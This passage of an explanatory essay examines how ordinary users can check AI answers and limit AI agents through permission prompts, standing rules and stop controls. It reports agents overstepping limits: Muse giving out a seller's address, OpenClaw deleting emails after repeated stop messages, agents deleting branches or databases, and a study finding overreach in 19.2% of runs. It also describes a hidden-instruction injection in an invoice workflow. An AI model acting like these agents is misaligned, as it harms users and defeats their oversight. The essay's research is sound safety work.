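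Explanations may still be useful. In 32 cases, participants switched to the right answer after reading an analysis that reached a wrong one, perhaps because the analysis reminded them of something they knew. Lay users have less relevant knowledge to recall, so they will probably gain more from an explanation that points to something they can check, such as "this assumes you are not taking blood thinners", than from one that describes the biology.

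### Deciding first and stating confidence

Another common proposal is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with and makes a disagreement obvious. Participants did this in both medical experiments, and some still gave up right answers. Deciding first may have prevented other mistakes, but neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

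It also depends on knowledge that a lay user may not have. A person who has no idea what their rash is can only guess, and has little reason to defend that guess against a chatbot that is more likely to be right. Committing to a requirement might work better. For example, a founder who cannot code can write down, before seeing the app, that no customer may see another customer's address, and then check whether the app meets that requirement.

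Fawzy and colleagues suggest that coding tools should state their assumptions and say where they are uncertain. This is attractive for lay users because they don't have to find the mistake themselves. A patient who reads that the chatbot is unsure about a dose can ask a pharmacist. But their survey did not test such warnings, and the warnings help only if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. A user cannot tell from a single answer whether the confidence is calibrated, and in medicine or law may never find out which answers were right.

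People's confidence is not a dependable guide either. After reading the AI's analysis, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment became more confident in 35.9% of cases and less confident in only 5.1%. Some of the added confidence was justified, because their accuracy also improved. But the models' answers were wrong in 35.0% of cases, so a reader who weighed each analysis well should probably have lost confidence more often.

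## Deciding what an agent may do

Checking a result comes too late once an agent has sent a message or deleted a file, so users also have to decide in advance which actions to allow.

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day Muse had made a deal with a buyer, given out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb was out and didn't know about the visit.

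He had given Muse some permission, though. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports Robb's account that a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the pickup, but that he expected to approve any visit separately. Meta began an investigation. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) says it was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. If the setting did cover the pickup, a permission that seemed to be for answering questions about a keyboard also let Muse tell a stranger where Robb lived.

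### From the agent's choice to the action

The model inside an agent can send an email only by writing a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as the recipient and the attached file. A surrounding program, often called a harness, checks the call against the user's permissions, then runs the tool, blocks it or asks the user. If the tool runs, the harness passes the result back to the model, which chooses its next step. One session can include hundreds of these calls.

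Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each service lists the name and description of every tool it offers, along with the details the tool needs. An agent can discover new tools while it works, and no central authority checks that the descriptions are complete.

The permission check is the last point at which the harness can stop an action. A limit that program code applies there is an enforced rule, unlike the typed instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost. But someone still has to decide what the code should let through, and there are three common ways to do this:

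- The user approves each action. The agent pauses and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse what it is about to do.
- A second model reviews each action and either lets it through or refers it to the user.
- The user sets standing rules, which settle a whole class of actions in advance, for example that the agent may never spend money.

### What current products offer

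Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research proposals and tried out five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. They found that the products tended towards one of two extremes: prompting users frequently, or relying on a model reviewer that users could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked users to approve every action that a permission covered and did not let them approve anything in advance. Its agent mode operated a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser, and opened Gmail freely. Codex let users switch its model reviewer on or off, but only for all tools in a session at once.

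The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little harm, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. But users who chose "Needs approval" could not have predicted that the model would sometimes infer their approval instead of asking for it.

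None of the 21 research proposals fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules and enforcement by ordinary program code. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### Comparing the three designs

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared the three designs in a study of 113 US adults who worked outside the software industry. Each participant supervised the same scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the user had given.

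The participants who used standing rules began by setting one for each of four categories of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These categories describe in everyday terms what an action does, so one rule can cover many tools with unfamiliar names. For each category, participants could let the assistant act automatically, require it to ask first, or forbid the action.

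| | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the better protection did not come from refusing everything.

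The standing rules protected people poorly mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "automatically" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 actions ran automatically, and "never" rules blocked the remaining 31.

Participants didn't know what would happen that day, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. They couldn't have known that a "never" rule for private information would block two overreach actions and nothing useful, and only ten of 35 chose it. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions across the group.

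The model reviewer's result also depended on participants' decisions. The reviewer let eight necessary actions through and referred ten actions to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Overreach therefore went ahead in this group only when a participant approved it. A reviewer in a real product could also let overreach through by mistake, which this experiment did not test.

Participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection.

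### Mistake or consent?

These figures count every approval of an unrequested action as a failure to block overreach, but users may have wanted some of those actions.

| Overreach action approved when prompted | Approval of each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 | 37 of 44 | 31 of 31 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
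| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 | 18 of 44 | 15 of 23 |
| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 | 13 of 44 | 15 of 31 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 | 17 of 44 | 19 of 31 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport. Someone about to catch a flight may be glad that an assistant offers to confirm it, and saying yes to a clear offer is ordinary consent. The prompt worked if the person understood it and agreed, and the same could be true of the travel insurance.

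But the call does not explain the difference between the groups. When the call is excluded, participants approved 32% of overreach prompts if they decided on every action, 40% with model review and 61% with standing rules. It is also harder to see why so many people would want an assistant to read their private messages for a task that didn't require it.

Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so those who did see them were probably more willing to share from the start. This cannot explain the whole gap, because even counting everyone in the standing-rules group, the assistant read the private messages of 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 35% when people approved each action.

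Some participants also approved kinds of action they had ruled out before the simulated day. In the standing-rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that matched an earlier answer of "never". They may have changed their minds when they saw a specific offer and its price, or they may have approved the action without thinking about it. The study did not record their reasons, so it cannot distinguish informed consent from carelessness.

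The experiment has other limits. It had a single author, and participants risked no money or data of their own. The first 100 people were randomly assigned to a group, but everyone recruited later went into the standing-rules group to even out the numbers. When Yan checked the result using only the randomly assigned participants, standing rules still blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approval of each action, but only 16 of those participants had standing rules.

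A session of about 11 minutes also favours approving each action, because 18 prompts are few enough to read. Standing rules take time to set up, but only once, and could save more time over months of use. So the result is decent evidence against these four broad rules in a first session, but weak evidence against standing rules in general.

### How often agents go too far

Yan scripted the overreach, so the experiment cannot show how often real agents exceed their authorisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases. They ran four models, each in three harnesses and at low and high reasoning effort, and the agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3.

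Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent gives its suggestions but has already archived several threads and deleted a few promotions. Although the user loses nothing important, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the user asked only for advice and kept the decision. That seems right, since users cannot safely ask for advice about an inbox if the agent might act before they decide.

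More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overreached (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Protection against hackers would therefore leave much of this overreach in place.

The 19.2% figure is not a rate for everyday use. The researchers built the tasks around situations that had already caused agents to go wrong, and deliberately left out permission checks that might have stopped the agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

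Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. This is a correlation, so consulting the user may not have caused the difference. Another language model also played the user, and its instructions to refuse any proposal outside the task made it an unusually good supervisor. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of such proposals, so asking a real person may help less.

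Complaints from users show that agents can also ask too much. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reported instances of agents handling tasks in unexpected ways. Agents went beyond the task in 7.5% of these instances, took consequential actions without asking in 4.2%, and asked needlessly in 1.2%.

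These shares do not measure how common each problem is, because people post about what annoys or alarms them, and most of the communities were for programmers or enthusiasts. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures they had encountered most often differed from those most often reported on Reddit. Respondents also considered the more severe failures harder to notice. If that is true of lay users too, they cannot count on catching the worst actions afterwards.

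### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts work only if people read them. After answering many prompts, people develop approval fatigue and start to allow actions without considering them, much as the Therac-25 operators learned to clear routine stops.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

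Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users approve 93% of the prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because if 95% of an agent's requests were sensible, a perfectly attentive user would approve 95% of them. A better test is whether people still refuse the bad requests.

People who tire of permission prompts can often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 80 of them, a contributing cause was that the user had let the agent act without prompts, a setting popularly called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompts were uninformative because they showed commands but not their effects on files.

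These reports come mostly from programmers, and they can't show how often harm occurs because nobody knows how many sessions went well. But even programmers could not always tell what a command would do by reading it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. Lay users will presumably find such requests even harder to judge.

### Rewriting a command as its consequences

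Zhong and colleagues reproduce an approval prompt that Codex displayed after a user asked it to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, changed it and searched for the result. The important part was the command that made the change, `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`. The user could approve the script once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i".

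A prompt for a lay user could describe the consequences:

> The agent would change every "hello" to "replaced" in the file "foo", which is in your home folder, outside this project. It would not keep a copy of the old version.

The second button could read "Yes, and let the agent edit any file it can reach this way without asking". This label is much easier to understand because it describes what the agent may do and where. It also shows that the convenient button grants far more than the current request needs.

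The rewriting also loses detail. The plain version doesn't specify whether the command changes parts of words, but a programmer could tell from the original that it does, turning "Othello" into "Otreplaced".

Describing a command in plain language becomes dangerous if the software misunderstands the command. The original prompt was hard to read, but it was accurate. With "-i", `sed` changes the file itself, and without it, `sed` only displays the changed text. If the software overlooked those two characters, the new prompt might read "Show the file 'foo' with every 'hello' replaced", and a user would approve a permanent change thinking it was a preview.

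Similar errors can undermine standing rules. Yan built a classifier, based on Claude Sonnet 5, that sorts tools into consequence categories using their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of the tools it should have let through. When the software asked the user about uncertain cases, the share of missed tools fell to 11%, but needless prompts rose from 4% to 7%.

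The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones may be lower. However, it included no tools with deceptive descriptions. The classifier also judged each tool without looking at the details of a particular call, so it could not distinguish a harmless use of a flexible tool from a risky one. The experiment with 113 people avoided all these errors because Yan assigned the categories by hand.

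### Consequences that build up over several steps

Even a perfect description of an agent's next action is sometimes not enough for a user to judge whether to allow it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

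They showed 80 volunteers requests like this through one of four prompt designs. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them about unsafe requests.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
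| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the consequence statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The user still had to judge whether this broke the original limit.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but this is uncertain. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the statement than with the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either design.

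The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description. That is acceptable for 12 decisions but could worsen fatigue over hundreds. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A person whose agent makes one bad request a month might not read as closely.

Like the rewritten command, the statement is only as good as the software behind it. In a separate test, the monitor that tracked where files came from detected 89.2% of 120 violations. In the remaining cases, the explanation would have looked complete and given the user no warning. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the recorded events behind it and mark where evidence is missing. This helps users who open the record and can follow it.

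### Narrower permissions

People could give each permission prompt more attention if there were fewer of them, but a broad standing rule can reduce the number of prompts by allowing too much. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" so that an agent can search a sales folder may also have allowed it to search every other folder, because the permission covers every use of the search tool.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces Conleash, a program that offers users narrower choices. When an agent tries to email a brochure, the user can allow this recipient and this type of file without allowing all future emails. Program code then lets similar calls through and prompts the user again when a call exceeds that limit. In 50 recorded agent sessions, Conleash detected 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded the user's limits.

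Conleash lets people give an agent lasting permissions that cover less than a whole tool. In a small study, 16 people granted these 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of them preferred Conleash to the usual prompts. This suggests that some people choose "ask" because the alternatives are too broad, not because they want to decide every time. But the study measured what people chose and preferred, not whether they chose well, and a narrow rule can still be wrong.

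An agent can take some actions without asking first if the user can reverse them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Over 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. But this works only for changes to files. YoloFS still has to ask before an agent reads something secret, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

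Giving out Robb's address was a disclosure of this kind. A narrower rule could have let Muse discuss the price but made it ask before giving out the address or agreeing to a visit. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a limit on folders or recipients, because the agent uses the same tool to send every reply. Code could search outgoing messages for a stored address, but recognising when a chat about a keyboard has become an appointment probably takes another model, which can also make mistakes.

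## Rules, settings and stop buttons whose effect is hidden

A user who has set a limit on an agent still needs to know whether the limit will hold. That depends on what enforces it, which the screen often doesn't show.

### Rules, instructions and habits

Suppose a shop owner counts on her agent to show her every invoice before sending it. She may have switched on a setting that requires her approval, so program code holds each invoice until she clicks. She may instead have typed "always show me invoices first", an instruction the model usually follows. Or she may have done neither, and the agent has happened to show her the last forty invoices.

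On an ordinary day these look identical, because each time an invoice appears, she approves it and the agent sends it. They differ when something changes. The code still works if the model misunderstands a request, though it may not cover a second route, such as attaching the invoice to a chat message. The typed instruction can drop out of a long conversation, as Summer Yue's did, or the model can give it less weight than something it reads later. The habit can end with the next update, and nobody promised the owner it would continue.

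In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan uses the term "perceived control contract" for the limit a person relies on when letting an agent continue without asking again. People infer this limit from documentation, settings, their own instructions and the agent's past behaviour, and treat it as a single limit. The software may enforce all of it, part of it or none.

Some limits are better written as instructions to the AI than enforced by code. Code can block emails to new addresses, but it cannot easily apply "don't chase customers who have just lost a relative". A sensible user would use code to block the few things that must never happen and write instructions for the rest, but she can do this only if she knows which of her limits are enforced.

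### Thirty failures with coding agents

Yan looked for such failures in public fault reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A search returned 1,161 candidate reports. Yan screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes. In each episode, the agent acted, or its controls changed state, in a way the user did not expect, with real consequences.

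| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it | 17 | A "demo mode" for screen sharing also switched off a user's permissions for three days |
| The user did not know that the agent could do something | 5 | The address a user signed in with ended up in ten saved versions of their code |
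| The user relied on a written instruction as if code enforced it | 5 | An agent deleted thousands of current notes after the user asked it to remove only old ones and to show them first |
| The user understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | 3 | Gemini CLI deleted a branch, a separate line of work in Git, despite rules against it |

The Gemini CLI user wrote rules against dangerous commands and checked the program's own list, which showed 14 of the rules as active. The agent still deleted the branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands, the text commands an agent sends to the operating system.

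Such plain defects account for only three of the 30 episodes, and the only evidence for one of those is a single user's reading of their own logs. Making the control more reliable would not have helped in the 17 cases of unclear enforcement, because it already worked as designed. The product's own diagnostic check reported no problem during the three days of "demo mode".

Hidden limits also blocked actions that users wanted. Some people gave Codex's desktop app full access and set it to "never" ask for approval, which sounds like permission for everything. The app still refused to delete files they had told it to delete, and the only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". A separate saved mode, which they could not see, determined whether the app could delete the files. Because they had chosen "never", they also got no prompt to approve the deletion.

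### Where a limit can fail

An action passes through several parts of an agent before it takes effect, and a user's limit can fail at any of them. Yan distinguishes six stages and classifies each episode by the stage where the limit stopped working.

| Stage | Example | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: the agent loads the written rules that the model reads | Rules in a project's subfolder never loaded | 4 |
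| Permission: code checks the action against the user's rules | Gemini CLI listed 14 rules but did not apply them | 5 |
| Interface: the screen or a tool's output informs the user and the agent | A tool's status note wrongly stated that the user or another program had changed some files | 5 |
| Executor: a command runs | A command to move folders failed, so the agent deleted the originals | 6 |
| Saved state: stored settings and schedules carry over | A stored snapshot brought back data that a filter had removed | 5 |
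| Recovery: the agent resumes or restores earlier work | A resumed task displayed an old history as the current one | 5 |

The subfolder case shows how reasonable design choices can combine to keep a rule from taking effect. A Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The agent loaded those rules only when it opened a file with its dedicated file-reading tool. In Auto Mode, however, the product instructed the agent to prefer shell commands for reading and writing files, so the agent edited files in those folders without loading the rules.

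One of its commands wrote an invisible character into a text file. The damaged file went into the project's history and then into the backups. The user noticed days later, when Git stopped treating the file as text, and restoring the backup brought the damage back.

The rules might not have prevented this error, but the user couldn't tell that they weren't in force. Of the three tests of an intelligible control, the rules failed on reach, because they covered one way of opening a file and not another, and on visible result, because the screen looked the same whether or not the agent had loaded them. This was also a mode problem, because changing the mode changed how the agent opened files and therefore whether the rules applied. Users could not tell this from the name "Auto Mode".

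Yan wants interfaces to show where a permission applies. When the user hands over a task, the interface should display which part of the agent enforces a limit, which actions the limit covers and for how long, and what could switch it off or get around it. A developer could use all of this information, but the shop owner might get most of the benefit from two accurate labels, such as "The app blocks this" beside an enforced rule and "The AI will try to follow this" beside an instruction. Nobody has yet tested the full display or the labels.

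### Noticing too late

None of the 30 reports described anyone noticing the problem before the action began. In nine episodes the user noticed during the action, in five after it but before it had further effects, and in 16 only after damage had occurred.

The zero is less striking than it looks, because Yan included only episodes with real consequences, and a person who spots a bad command in time has no accident to report. The 16 late discoveries are more informative, though the same selection affects them. Discovering the problem late didn't always lead to disaster. Of all 30 episodes, 10 caused little or no damage, 12 caused material damage on the user's own machine, five were worse and three are unknown.

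Yan coded the study's cases alone and did not carry out a planned check of the coding's consistency. The selection favoured well-documented incidents, some of which came from the same underlying defect, so the counts don't show how often agents fail in these ways or which product is safest.

Most of the users were experienced developers who had logs, version history and often the product's source code. Several switched to something they could inspect. One, for example, added a program that checks every file change by the agent's helpers before it happens. Lay users mostly can't do this, though a consumer app may have fewer overlapping rules to confuse them.

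### Sharing settings in Meta AI and ChatGPT

Even a single button that works as designed can mislead people. In June 2025, users of Meta's AI app were publishing private conversations in its Discover feed, which anyone could read. They had pressed Share, and some seemed to think this saved the chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). The published chats included confessions, medical details and legal problems.

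Meta said chats were private unless a person chose to share them. DIGIT quotes a pop-up in the app that told users the prompts they posted "are public and visible to everyone". But Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition that more than 10,000 people signed, said the app had no clear icons or familiar cues to show that a chat was going public, and did too little to slow people down. On most phones, Share opens a list of people and apps to choose from, so someone who expects that list may not read a pop-up closely.

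Meta later added a new warning that prompts could become public, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta AI Adds Warning That All Prompts, Including Those With Personal Information*. By then most posts in the feed came from Meta's own accounts, though ordinary users' conversations still sometimes appeared.

ChatGPT had a similar problem that summer. When a user shared a chat, the app displayed a small checkbox to "make this chat discoverable". The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* reports that fainter text underneath read "Allows it to be shown in web searches." This explanation was accurate, but people usually open this window to send a chat to someone, and PC Gamer points out that they could take "discoverable" to mean that the recipient would be able to see it.

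Fast Company found thousands of these conversations in Google's results, Fortune (2025) reports. The conversations did not directly identify the users, but several contained enough detail to help someone work out who wrote them. OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", but a day after Fast Company's report it announced that it would remove the option. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said users had to opt in twice, by choosing a chat to share and then ticking the box, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. He also accepted that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

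Both companies could correctly say that users had chosen to publish, but a person can click twice without understanding what the control does. Neither case includes a measurement of how many people were mistaken. Users' beliefs are inferred from what they posted, and some may have wanted an audience. Still, it seems unlikely that many people meant to show strangers their medical questions.

Removing the option prevents any further mistakes with it, but also takes it away from people who wanted to publish a useful conversation. A warning keeps the option but depends on people reading it. Neither remedy undoes earlier exposure. OpenAI said it was working to get the chats removed from search engines, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already saved.

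### Stopping OpenClaw from a phone

Yue's case is best known for the instruction her agent lost, but she also wrote that she "couldn't stop it from my phone" and had to run to her Mac mini, the computer running OpenClaw (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

Her screenshots, which Willison describes, show that she asked the agent what was going on at 6:00 pm. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. It labelled one a "nuclear option" that would move everything older than February 15 to the trash unless it was on a list to keep. Another carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

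She ended the program at the computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200 of her emails as irreversibly deleted, though email services often keep trashed messages for a while.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes her saying that she had become overconfident. Her self-criticism is fair when applied to the rehearsal on a small inbox, but it doesn't explain why plain English instructions failed to stop the agent. The most likely explanation is how OpenClaw sorts messages.

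A part of OpenClaw called the Gateway receives what the user types. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* explains that the Gateway handles messages that begin with a slash, such as "/stop", as well as certain stop phrases without the slash. Other text goes to the model as conversation. A message telling the system to stop is therefore an enforced control if the Gateway recognises it and only a request to the model if it doesn't, but the two look the same to the user in the chat window.

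Within days of the incident, a new version added "stop openclaw" and the exact words "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example of punctuation that the program would now accept. They don't mention Yue, but the new phrases closely resemble her messages, which suggests that at least two of those messages had reached the model as ordinary remarks, if they reached it in time at all.

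OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists about twenty English phrases that stop a task, including the third one Yue tried. This is an improvement, since a frightened person will probably type one of them. But a phrase only works if it is the entire message. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so the program would presumably pass it to the model, which could disregard it.

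The strict matching keeps the system from ending the task when a user writes "stop by the supplier's website and check the price". A dedicated button would remove the ambiguity, because it is separate from the text the user types.

Even an ordinary correction can have different effects, depending on a setting the user may have chosen months ago. By default, a message sent while the agent is working guides the task the next time the model takes in new text. One alternative setting holds the message until the task is over, and another ends the task at once. "Leave the invoices alone" could therefore take effect in time, arrive too late or end the task.

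Users can also easily misjudge what a stop command will stop. The "/stop" command ends the current run, clears the messages waiting behind it and stops any helper agents, according to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of the change to the program. It then reports how many helpers it stopped, so the user has something to check. But to stop a process that the agent has started in the background, according to the documentation, users should ask the agent to run a separate command containing an identification code. A lay user is unlikely to know that such a process exists.

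Yue had been reaching her agent through a chat service. Tsai (2026) notes in *OpenClaw 2.0* that OpenClaw released an iPhone app in June 2026 that replaced such workarounds and lets people approve actions by voice. The app makes it easier to supervise an agent away from the computer, though approving actions is different from stopping them.

### Stops that leave the user unsure

Users' attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six of Yan's 30 episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in eight. Users did not try to intervene in five episodes, and the outcome of the other three is unknown.

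In one case, a Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" after the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to fix the situation by running a command that reverts files to an earlier version, without checking whether they contained unsaved work. The user had meant "do nothing more", but the model apparently treated "STOP" as including an instruction to undo its edits.

Other users could not tell what had already happened. In an incident with Codex, one part of the system reported an error although another had completed the change. Trying again is the natural response to an error, and the second attempt created duplicate work. A payment page that shows an error after charging the card creates the same problem.

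Another Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown, finished the work and carried on. After two restarts, the newer conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. Pressing it might have resumed the task harmlessly or repeated steps that had already had real effects. The user decided not to press it, which was prudent but depended on knowing that Continue might repeat steps.

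Users who reported a related fault traced its cause, and Yan confirmed it in the code. When Codex resumed a task, it read its saved records backwards and skipped any it could not interpret. One kind of record sometimes stored a usage figure as a decimal, such as 82.0, which this part of the program could not read. Codex then reused a record number, and the history on the screen froze at an older point, although the later work was still on the disk. The developers merged a fix on September 2, 2026. It prevents new cases but does not repair histories already stuck, and affected users had to edit the saved files by hand.

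### What a working stop needs

A stop button should halt the agent, list what the agent has completed and offer a way to undo it. For example, a woman might ask an agent to call off a party, then realise it has picked the wrong date and press Stop.

| Task | When the agent stops | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Email 12 guests | 5 sent, 1 uncertain, 6 not sent | Write to the first six guests with a correction |
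| Delete the calendar entry | Done | Restore it from the calendar's bin |
| Cancel the caterer | Not started | None needed |

The halt has to cover everything the agent has started, including queued emails, helper agents, background processes and scheduled retries. It should also prevent new actions, even well-meant repairs like the one in the Gemini CLI case. But stopping instantly is not always safest. If the agent is halfway through moving a folder, an immediate halt could leave some files in each place, so the program may need to finish or reverse that step and then report which it did.

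Program code should compile the list from the actions it ran, because a model's account can leave things out. The agent may have handed the "uncertain" email to the mail service just before the stop and never received confirmation. If the list counted that email as unsent, the agent might send it twice when the user resumed. The user doesn't need technical knowledge to understand that five guests have had the message and a sixth may have.

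Yan makes similar proposals. After stopping a task, the user should see lasting confirmation and be able to tell completed actions from cancelled ones, and a retry should not be able to repeat a change. For a repeating task, the screen should show how many times it has run and when it will end. A recovery screen should show which version it restores and what it will repeat, and should keep restoring the conversation separate from restoring files or outside accounts. An agent can return a conversation to yesterday's state without recalling an email it sent this morning.

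Yan presents these as requirements that still need testing. They also assume that the user has time to press the button. In an incident reported by Wang and colleagues, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. A stop button doesn't help at that speed, so the protection has to come earlier, from a rule that blocks the action or from a delay like the one in YoloFS, which holds an agent's file changes until the user accepts them.

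### When only someone outside can stop it

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 types, which can overlap. In 81 incidents, users lacked an easy way to pause, redirect or limit the system. In 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the system or hand over to a person, but did not regain control. The databases over-represent severe, publicly reported cases, so these numbers are not failure rates.

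Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to give instructions. Yue needed a second device to regain control. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was out, and he couldn't stop it from his phone. The neighbours called the police, who entered the apartment and unplugged it. At an Australian telecommunications company, a program kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and it took an administrator to end the episode.

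The speaker was much simpler than a modern agent, but it had a plug, and Yue could also get to the computer that was doing the damage. A person whose agent runs on a company's servers can't get to the machine. The nearest equivalent may be to open the email or bank account itself and withdraw the agent's access there, and it helps to learn how before it becomes urgent.

Sometimes only the company could correct a chatbot's behaviour. During a two-hour conversation in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist who was trying to get it to return to normal web searches. He could close the window, but had no control that would change how the chatbot behaved within the conversation. Microsoft eventually responded by limiting the length of conversations for everyone. Wang and colleagues argue that users need more controls between handing over a whole task and switching the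 system off.

### Effects that nobody can undo

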